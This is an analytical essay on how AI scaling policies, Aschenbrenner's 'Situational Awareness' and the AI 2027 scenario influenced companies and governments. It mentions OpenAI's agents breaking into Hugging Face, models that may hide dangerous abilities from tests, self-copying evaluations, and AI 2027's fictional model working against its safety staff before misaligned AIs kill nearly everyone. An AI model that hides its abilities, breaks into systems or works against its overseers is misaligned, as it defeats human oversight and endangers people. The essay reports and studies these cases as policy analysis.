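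Anthropic would probably have published some kind of safety policy in 2023 or 2024 without METR. METR's most likely contributions are the tests for self-copying, which Anthropic developed in consultation with Christiano and the group, and the promise to stop if safeguards fell behind. The White House commitments contained no such promise. Anthropic called the promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for the idea.

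### From one company to many, and into law

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Anthropic (2026) says its own example led to both. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025), a critique in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose authors speak only for themselves, quotes the frameworks at length, and their designs are clearly similar. OpenAI promised new tests every time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic had promised them at every fourfold increase. DeepMind plans "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold meant to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous level.

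Testing at multiples of effective compute is a fairly specific practice to share, so borrowing is likely. But OpenAI had a way to learn about METR's methods other than Anthropic's policy. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, an early critical review, mentions that OpenAI's long safety testing of GPT-4 and earlier models had included prototypes of METR's evaluations. We also can't tell from the resemblance whether OpenAI or DeepMind would have published something anyway.

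In May 2024, governments took over much of the work of pressing companies to adopt scaling policies. At an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. Later that year, *The current state of RSPs* counted three companies with something like a scaling policy and several more that had committed to publish one by February. Meta's framework and xAI's draft are both dated February 2025, which suggests that the deadline prompted them. METR and Anthropic had already provided a template, but the slower companies didn't write their own policies until governments pressed them to at the summit.

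By early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI. Williams and Freund also describe the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules, which require large developers to publish similar documents.

Karnofsky makes the same connection. He thinks a requirement to have something like a scaling policy is a substantial part of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close, but he doesn't think any government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about what companies can do without slowing down, so a law can much more easily require what developers already do. METR had hoped that field-tested policies would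 improve later regulation. They helped bring in a duty to publish a framework, but not a comparable duty to pause.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause on 24 February 2026. The previous major version of its policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), had described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

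| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic can't make acceptable | Pause, with an exception that grew over time | No general duty to pause |
| Keeping weights safe from states | Expected at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Required, but mostly undefined | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Account of the overall risk | Reports on particular dangers | A public report every three to six months |

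Anthropic kept its existing level 3 protections and a conditional promise to delay. It will delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, though the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if all its competitors at that level can show strong safety measures that it can't yet match.

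Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If only the careful developers pause, the careless ones set the pace, and those who paused lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

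The danger levels had also turned out to be unclear. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models began passing most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, and it couldn't show that it was high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The higher levels might also have demanded security that RAND considers currently impossible and likely to require help from national security agencies.

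Enterprise AI World's headline links the change to threats from the US Department of Defense, with which Anthropic was in a dispute that month. The threats may have affected the timing or reception of the change, but they can't explain its origin, because Karnofsky says he began pushing for it in February 2025.

METR's 2023 proposal let a developer keep scaling if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other way to stop them, but the developer had to say openly that its own work was no longer safe. The first version of Anthropic's policy was stricter and let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe. As Williams and Freund point out, the second version extended this exception to cases where any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent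 safeguards. That change brought the policy closer to METR's proposal. Version 3.0 includes a weaker form of METR's disclosure condition, since Anthropic says it will acknowledge in its reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to accept it. They think Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option, and had already thought a pause was unlikely. But they also think the pledge had made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that a report admitting high risk won't cause as much alarm as a pause. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. If only regulation can solve the collective action problem, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder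 for it. A commenter under Karnofsky's post was harsher, accusing him of shirking responsibility on government regulation.

Karnofsky answers that he doesn't believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, so admitting this does little harm. He expected that in the political climate of early 2026, a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals recruit and raise money. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he has very little confidence that he could define them in advance.

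### Did a policy ever delay anything?

The best evidence that a scaling policy changed a costly decision is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks. To release a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make it very hard for users to extract help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have reached its current level of protection without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized classifiers, separate AI systems that screen the model's inputs and outputs, largely because the policy required strong protection.

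Teams that hadn't built the classifiers had to fit them into Anthropic's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, rule on exemptions, and get partner companies to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities or their own views of what was dangerous. Karnofsky says a publicly declared goal, with a designated officer responsible for it, got them to work together.

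He helped invent scaling policies, so he has a motive to believe that they work. But his account is specific, he was advising on the policy while much of this happened, and he admits he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. There was also a commercial cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply to a critic that biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are and that competitors use this to win customers. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reprinted the reply in autumn 2026.

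The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work faster and to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal files as large as model weights. Karnofsky approves of the expansion but worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from duller measures that protect against many kinds of attack.

Evidence that the policy delayed a model is much harder to find. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, and neither its own review of the policy nor Karnofsky's account describes a model that had to wait for them. Anthropic says only that the costs were reasonable.

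Some of the more demanding promises disappeared before Anthropic had to act on them. In October 2024 it turned the self-copying threshold, the part most closely tied to METR's expertise, into a "checkpoint" that calls for further tests and faster preparation but doesn't automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that self-copying abilities at the original threshold didn't need level 3 protection, which may well have been right. The first policy had also promised to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause, but Collman and colleagues found this promise missing from the March 2025 version. When Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause, its leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the requirements in that time without a pause, possibly for years, or something with a similar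 effect.

The clearest delay at Anthropic seems to have had a cause other than its scaling policy. Amodei says that the company had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, and that it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. He was defending his record when he wrote this, but he attributes the delay to the need for stronger safeguards against cyberattacks and doesn't attribute it to the scaling policy. Williams and Freund note that cyber operations were never a formal category in the old policy, and that version 3.0 dropped the references to them. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 are a better candidate for a delay caused by such a policy, because they came as one of its models approached the "critical" cyber level in its framework, but they also followed the break-in at Hugging Face.

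The pledge did have an unintended effect on Anthropic. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down alone, at great cost and, in Karnofsky's view, with little public benefit. He says this created enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But a policy of this kind penalises a company for finding dangers in its own models, which is a reason to have someone else test them.

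Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal for him. He wanted policies that would push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that regulators could adopt later, and build agreement about the risks. By that standard the first policy did fairly well. But in its 2023 text, METR told readers to expect a halt if accurate tests found dangerous abilities, and suggested that some dangers might call for an indefinite pause. Any reader who believed this and then decided that pressing for a legal halt was less urgent was relying on a promise that Anthropic later withdrew.

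### Unreasonable confidence

The self-fulfilling objection concerns that reader. Collman and colleagues support the objection best, because they criticize the frameworks' reasoning and their case doesn't depend on anyone breaking a promise.

Collman and colleagues argue that the companies plan only for dangers they can name. Anthropic, for example, promised to make a compelling case that no danger outside its tests posed substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues see poor understanding as a reason for more caution, so they think leaving the danger out was the wrong response.

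Collman and colleagues have a similar complaint about the tests. A model that passes a test of some dangerous ability has at least that much of it, but one that fails may still have the ability, because a better prompt or further training could bring it out, or because the model hid it. Yet the frameworks tend to treat test results as facts about the model. DeepMind, for example, writes of models that "pose risks", where Collman and colleagues would write of models that DeepMind *assesses* to pose risks. None of the five companies they reviewed puts a number on the chance of missing a dangerous ability, or on the remaining risk it would accept. However, OpenAI's 2023 framework did allow further development of models still rated "high" risk after safeguards, a level that included helping people with basic training to create biological or chemical threats.

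Older industries quantify the risk of catastrophic failure. Collman and colleagues note that NASA, for example, often publishes its estimates, along with the level of risk at which it would stop. They suspect that companies haven't published a total for frontier AI because an honest one would look indefensible.

If they are right, the spread of the frameworks made things worse. METR, a respected outside group, proposed a type of document to companies. The companies wrote their versions without the hard numbers, and legislators then required large developers to have one. A developer could now call itself responsible without saying how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Khlaaf and West describe a similar decline in military AI, where weaker standards become normal once institutions adopt them.

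Some of the early arguments for scaling policies fit this story. *RSPs are pauses done right* complained that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, and it offered scaling policies as the concrete proposal that needed public support. Even the name seemed to imply that scaling would continue. Oliver Habryka, another early critic, said that many of his concerns were about the term itself, and *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* suggested the name "Conditional Pause Commitments". METR edited its post a month after publication because readers feared it would seem to present scaling policies as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate global pause if one were possible. The edited post says that METR doesn't intend them to replace regulation, now or in the future.

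Weeks before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* for publishing imperfect commitments. He conceded much of the criticism, agreeing that the commitments were often vague, lacked extensive justification and would need changing. He compared them to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases early to find out what is wrong with it.

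Karnofsky also explains why he doesn't expect risk estimates like those for nuclear plants soon. Risk assessment for a nuclear plant covers a limited set of accidents that could damage the reactor core. To do the same for AI and biological weapons, an analyst would need to know which weapons a future model could help build, whom it could help and by how much, and which safeguards would stop them. There are no past incidents to count and no such models to study. Mature methods could take decades to develop, and the companies aren't waiting for them. He would therefore like critics to focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the open questions.

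Collman and colleagues could accept nearly all of this and still say that a guess with wide error bars is better than no number. They seem to be right on this point, since a rough first version of a policy could include a rough first estimate of the risk.

The larger disagreement is about what would have happened without the frameworks. They did harm if governments would otherwise have demanded the kind of proof they require for nuclear plants, because the frameworks offered a less demanding substitute, but even a vague framework was a gain if the alternative was no requirements at all. Collman and colleagues don't give an example of a government that shelved a stricter rule because the frameworks existed, and the political turn that Anthropic describes would have made strict federal rules unlikely in the United States anyway. That only weakly favours Karnofsky, because officials seldom record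 the rules they never considered.

His argument also depends on later versions being better, and version 3.0 is a mixed result. Its promise is weaker, but Anthropic must now assess the overall risk in its new reports and explain whether, and why, the benefits justify it. Collman and colleagues had asked for much the same, writing that a company should either stop or state explicitly why continuing is worthwhile. Their critique probably didn't cause the change, since Karnofsky was pushing for a rewrite before it appeared and neither he nor the new policy credits it. Anthropic does revise the policy often, and had issued four more versions by July 2026. But version 3.0 still doesn't require the company to publish a probability of catastrophe, or the highest probability it would accept.

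## "Situational Awareness" and the argument for a race with China

Hobbhahn, Clymer and Greenblatt wrote for companies in a race that these writers would rather have avoided. If any outside text helped cause reckless development, a more likely candidate is *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay series published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race and win. He argued over 165 pages that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, that China could steal it or catch up, and that the American government would end up taking charge.

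Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which the company considered a leak. He then founded an investment fund for AGI, which he launched alongside "Situational Awareness". He counts as an independent writer because he had left OpenAI, but he stood to gain if investors adopted his views.

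Aschenbrenner also kept close ties to people at the companies. He says the essay is based on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. The people he thanks include Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led his team at OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky.

### From trend lines to a government project

The argument starts by extrapolating from OpenAI's models, which Aschenbrenner writes went in four years from roughly the abilities of a preschooler (GPT-2) to those of a smart high-schooler (GPT-4). He estimates that the computing power behind the best models grows roughly threefold a year and that better algorithms provide a similar gain. Together, these multiply to roughly tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He adds "unhobbling", which means removing limits on a model's use of abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools or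 letting it work through a problem in steps. He therefore expected a second jump of the same size by 2027, to a model that could do an AI researcher's job.

Many copies of that model could then automate AI research and produce superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before the end of the decade. Whichever country built it first would gain a decisive economic and military advantage, so he thought "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

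Aschenbrenner thought the leading companies treated security as an afterthought. He wanted them to protect their algorithms and model weights against Chinese spies, because a lead means little if a rival can steal the technology. He also wanted a comfortable lead for safety reasons, because a country only weeks ahead of its rival couldn't risk slowing down at the most dangerous moment.

Aschenbrenner concluded that no start-up could handle superintelligence and predicted that the US government would set up some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also thought that it should. This makes his forecast a good candidate for a self-fulfilling prophecy, since some of the people who might read the essay could make it come true.

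### Attention in politics

The essay spread quickly. Less than three weeks after it appeared, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed ten takeaways, warning that Aschenbrenner relied on a lot of speculation but calling the essay a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. By November, a set of lecture slides, Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024), also covered the essay.

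In September 2024, six weeks before her father won the presidential election, Ivanka Trump recommended *Situational Awareness* on X and repeated its forecast of AGI by 2027. She held no office, though, and her recommendation doesn't show that anyone in government decided anything differently. Vice President JD Vance later said he had read a different text, the scenario *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show that it changed a decision either.

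### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The most striking match between the essay and an official document is in the annual report that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published on 19 November 2024. The first recommendation in the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

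The Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill orders for it before others. Tong and Martina reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission gave no specific investment strategies.

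In June, Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project, and five months later the Commission recommended one. There is no documented link between the essay and the recommendation, though the timing makes it natural to infer one. None of the chapter's first 307 endnotes, which cover most of the part on AI, cites Aschenbrenner or the essay. This is weak evidence against influence, because the Commission gave no endnotes for the recommendation and credited no one for the idea.

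The wording doesn't point to the essay either. People often compare AI projects to the Manhattan Project, so the comparison isn't distinctive. A shared definition of AGI would have been better evidence, but the two definitions differ. Aschenbrenner meant a system that could do the work of an AI researcher. The USCC chapter describes systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That standard is much higher, and it is muddled because a system that only matches people can't also surpass the best of them.

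The best testimony comes from Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, who told Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues. He recalled telling them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China had pulled ahead. His argument differs from Aschenbrenner's. He didn't mention trend lines, a 2027 deadline or automated research, and his models for the project included the space race, which the government ran through contracts with industry. The published interview doesn't include any mention of the essay either, but Axios had shortened the interview, and people don't always remember where they first met an idea.

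The Commission had been working on the subject for months before the essay appeared. The chapter draws on the Commission's hearing of 1 February 2024, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), at which Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, gave an opening statement. Companies also had their own access to officials. In September 2024, the White House met leading AI and data-centre companies to discuss how to build data centres faster and power them.

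The essay may still have helped by making AGI a more familiar idea in Washington, so that Kuiken's proposal sounded less odd in the autumn than it would have in the spring. This is plausible, but nobody has produced a record of it. Without the essay, the Commission would very probably still have recommended a bigger American effort in AI, but it is less clear that the Commission would have made AGI the goal.

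### An older contest

American and Chinese leaders were treating AI as a contest long before 2024. The USCC chapter reports that Chinese commentators saw a "Sputnik moment" in May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo beat China's best Go player. Two months later, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2019, Washington restricted sales of American technology to Huawei, which went on to develop AI chips that compete with Nvidia's.

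American policy changed most in 2022. In August, President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which pays for domestic chip production. In September, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in some of the technologies he considered vital to national security. On 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands announced similar controls on equipment the following year.

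The government took these steps when Aschenbrenner was still unknown to most officials. The steps are strong evidence for reflection, because they show that the essay and the Commission's recommendation could both have grown out of a rivalry that was already shaping laws and budgets.

But the older contest was about chips, industrial strength and military uses of AI, and it had no defined end. The essay made AGI the goal and predicted when it would be reached. Much of the Commission's chapter is about the older contest. It compares the two countries' chips, cloud services, models and data, describes drones and surveillance systems that China's armed forces might use, and finds that the United States leads in most of the ingredients of AI. It gives no evidence of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, although Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards it. If the essay influenced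 the race argument at all, it probably did so by helping to turn a general wish to stay ahead into a wish to reach AGI first.

### Later race talk, and the money

Officials and advisers kept talking about a race in 2025. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, told Axios that he wasn't concerned about a lack of regulation at that point and would worry more if the United States were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". In July 2025 the White House titled its AI strategy *Winning the Race*.

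The link from the essay to these statements is only inferred, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a new model in January 2025 is a more immediate explanation. The model came much closer to the best American ones than many people had expected. When Axios asked about DeepSeek, Schriver called the timing of the news helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. An official could have come to the same view from that month's news without ever having heard of Aschenbrenner.

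The essay's effect on investment is easier to document, at least for one fund. Aschenbrenner launched the essay and his fund together, with the same thesis. By August 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Some investors would probably have backed him anyway because of his contacts, but he is unlikely to have raised so much without the essay.

It is much harder to credit the essay with the industry's own spending. Aschenbrenner opens by reporting that over the previous year, talk in San Francisco had moved from $10 billion computing clusters to $100 billion and then trillion-dollar ones. He describes companies already scrambling for power contracts and electrical transformers. Even if his fund had put all its money into one $100 billion cluster, it would have covered about 1.5% of the cost. Companies also had commercial reasons to expand, since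 they expected to sell what they built and feared that competitors would sell it first.

### Could the warning have made the race?

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published by the legal and security site Lawfare two months after the essay, came close to calling it self-fulfilling. Kannegieter warned that leaders who believe a contest is existential and will be over in a few years can rationalise almost anything to win it. His example is the domino theory, the Cold War fear that one country's fall to communism would topple its neighbours, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam. He feared that governments would nationalise AI companies, shut out foreign researchers or ban some large models, and so stifle the research and cooperation that could make AI safer. He also pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on his thesis.

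Critics of the Commission argued more directly that an American crash programme could create the competitor it was meant to beat. They thought China had probably not decided to race for AGI, and that its leaders would decide partly by watching the United States. Some compared the Commission's alarm to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles. The United States built up its arsenal in response, although the Soviet Union had only a handful. This is very close to Merton's example of two nations that arm because each expects war.

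Defenders of the essay can reply that Aschenbrenner was describing pressures that already existed. The companies were planning huge clusters, the chip controls were in force, and China had published its ambitions seven years earlier. Chinese leaders would still have seen all this if he had kept quiet, and they would have learned more about American intentions from it than from a former OpenAI employee. This reply is convincing for the rivalry as a whole but weaker for the specific call to reach AGI first, because the chip controls don't commit anyone to building AGI by a certain year.

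The government's later behaviour also counts against the strongest version of the charge. If the essay had been self-fulfilling, Washington would have moved towards taking over the leading companies. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later scorecard of the essay's forecasts, Dubach finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Most of the political changes Aschenbrenner expected have not happened or have reversed.

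### AGI by 2027, two years on

Kannegieter argued that AGI wasn't close, though some of his evidence looks weaker now than when he made the argument. If he was right, "Situational Awareness" frightened people with a false deadline. If AGI was close, officials would have become alarmed sooner or later just by watching the models improve.

Kannegieter cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that deliberately avoid language, to argue that models match patterns in their training data and don't reason. As of July 2024, the best model scored 43%, against a human average of 84%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model had scored 97.5% on the original version. Kannegieter also doubted that letting models work in steps would overcome their structural problems, because a model would still have to choose the right steps. Developers have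 since built their leading models around this method, and Dubach lists extra processing while answering among the essay's dated forecasts.

Kannegieter's survey evidence looks dated too. The AI researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines could automate work such as AI research by 2060. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claims to have a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The measurements are OpenAI's own. People still direct the system and choose the priorities, so it falls short of the automation the survey asked about, but 2060 now looks very late.

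Kannegieter's other objections are harder to judge. He cited an estimate that high-quality public training data could run out around 2028, which is still in the future. He argued that models can't learn much of human expertise from text because it has never been written down. Models still make things up, but this hasn't made them useless for research as he expected it would. Since 2027 hasn't begun, Aschenbrenner could still be wrong about AGI, even though he was closer than Kannegieter about the direction of progress.

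Kannegieter also criticizes how the essay presents its uncertainty, and this complaint doesn't depend on any benchmark. Aschenbrenner admits that his error bars are large and that comparing AI with human intelligence is flawed, but an official who read only a summary would remember his headline claim that "we will have built superintelligence" before the decade ends.

### What the race argument left behind

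Much of what Aschenbrenner asked for in "Situational Awareness" concerns securing the AI companies and controlling superintelligence. The chapters on these come before the one on prevailing over China. His argument for racing depends on achieving both goals, because the United States would have no lead if China could steal its AGI, and neither country would benefit from an AGI that nobody could control.

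The Commission's programme includes neither. Its two specific recommendations for AGI concern contracts and supplies. Elsewhere in the chapter, it wants to keep China-based investors off the boards of American technology start-ups, partly to prevent corporate espionage, but it doesn't recommend protecting model weights from state hackers. Asked whether people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken told Axios that there were definitely risks along the way, and that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government.

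Security continued to receive less government attention. Dubach contrasts the strict response Aschenbrenner expected with the commercial deals and looser export controls that followed. Companies improved their own security, but for other reasons. Anthropic had made security part of its scaling policy nine months before the essay, and OpenAI tightened its isolation of frontier work after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

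This uneven uptake is evidence that the essay reflected existing views rather than changing them. An official whom it had persuaded should have wanted the security as much as the speed, because Aschenbrenner presents them as parts of one plan. Hawks in Washington already believed the part that spread, and companies could welcome it because they could expect contracts and few new rules. Security would have cost them money and slowed their research. The uptake also fits the pattern that critics of minimal plans fear, in which readers keep the assumption of a race and drop the author's conditions.

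## AI 2027, official attention and expected timelines

No government decision has a documented link to "Situational Awareness". The evidence of official attention is stronger for *AI 2027*, a scenario published ten months later, because Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Its title also includes a year, so we can check whether forecasters moved their estimates towards 2027 after it came out.

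### The scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, and when he left he called for more openness from the top AI companies. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the advocacy group Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialised in AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

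The AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit, published the AI 2027 scenario on 3 April 2025. Its chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer, also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, a fund that invested early in Anthropic, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Vollmer gave feedback and helped with the website but didn't write the content.

The authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how governments and companies might respond to advanced AI, and on comments from more than 100 people. AI Futures Project's *About Us* lists researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the past players, along with congressional staffers and journalists. It also names Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Karnofsky and Bowman as reviewers of the scenario. So some of the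 people most likely to act on the scenario had encountered its ideas before the public did.

Until the end of 2026, the story is mostly about AI getting better at writing code. By early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with AI than it would without it. In early 2027, China steals the weights of a stronger model, which narrows OpenBrain's lead. An AI that can do the best human coder's job arrives in March 2027, one that can do the best AI researcher's job in August, and superintelligence in December. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that its newest model is working against them. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to slow down.

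The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on and the AI builds a successor that shares its aims. The United States and China make a deal to end their rivalry, but both countries' AIs are misaligned, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer kind of AI, and this works.

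The authors thought the race ending more likely. Lifland told Filan (2026), in episode 50 of a podcast on AI safety research, that they had also tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on a two- or three-month pause being long enough. They gave up because they couldn't make the politics realistic. So even the hopeful ending gives safety work only about as much time as Hobbhahn's imagined company would allow.

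*AI 2027* anticipates the objection that its forecast could be self-fulfilling. It says that it is a prediction, not a recommendation, and a footnote acknowledges that people sometimes mix the two in the hope of making a prophecy fulfil itself, then adds, "We emphatically are not doing this." The scenario could still have that effect without the authors intending it, just as the depositors in Merton's parable ruined their bank without meaning to.

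### The most likely year and the median

When the scenario came out, 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AGI but not their median, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The two can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the rest over later decades. The most likely year would be 2027, but the total wouldn't pass 50% until 2029.

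Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the scenario began in January 2024. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland says the scenario kept 2027 because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Alexander's introduction was more careful and had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. When the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that doomsday had been delayed. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new model, and that they mistook Lifland's settings in the model for Kokotajlo's. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved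 from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035.

### What Vance said

In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast (Douthat, 2025). Vance, a later guest, told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," but said he hadn't listened to the episode. He didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*.

Douthat then asked whether the US government would be capable of a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, given the arms race that Vance had described. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause if the United States did, and Americans might then find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He neither supported a pause nor ruled one out, and he didn't say that the paper had changed his mind about anything.

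One critic thinks this exchange shows that the scenario failed. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that readers broadly took it as a recommendation, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. Gyges blames the rewriting, which produced so much thriller material about China that it obscured the safety message. Gyges also objects that the Chinese AI is always misaligned and only the American one might be aligned, which makes AI safety and an American victory the same goal.

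A commenter under the post thought this reading of Vance was uncharitable. The commenter argued that American policymakers had seen new technology as a contest with China long before the scenario, so getting the vice president to treat a pause as even conceivable was an immense success for one piece of writing.

Both sides read too much into a short conversation. Douthat brought up loss of control and the pause himself, so Vance's willingness to discuss them doesn't show what he had remembered from the paper. Vance had described the arms race before Douthat asked about a pause, but he may have believed in it long before he read the paper. Vance would have given better evidence of influence if he had raised loss of control unprompted, or had said that he used to think differently.

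Gyges has a stronger case about the text itself. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, and a hurried reader could conclude that an American victory is the only hope. But in the race ending, the American decision to keep racing leads to everyone's death. Anyone who read that ending and decided that the United States should race harder misunderstood the story.

### Attention without action

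About a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast. Lifland says the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and gave his forecast as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that AGI is near, then announced the delay in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods".

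That phrase is Marcus's and shouldn't be treated as Krishnan's testimony. Taken literally, it implies Krishnan had believed in the 2027 date and relied on it, but he could equally have been annoyed that other people believed it. In either case, Marcus doesn't name a decision Krishnan would have made differently. Krishnan helped with the administration's work on a national AI framework, and in June 2026 he announced that he was leaving without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

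The complaint does suggest a possible harm. Officials who think a prominent warning has failed may discount the next one, even if the warning never made the prediction they remember. AI 2027 would then have affected government, but in a way its authors would not want.

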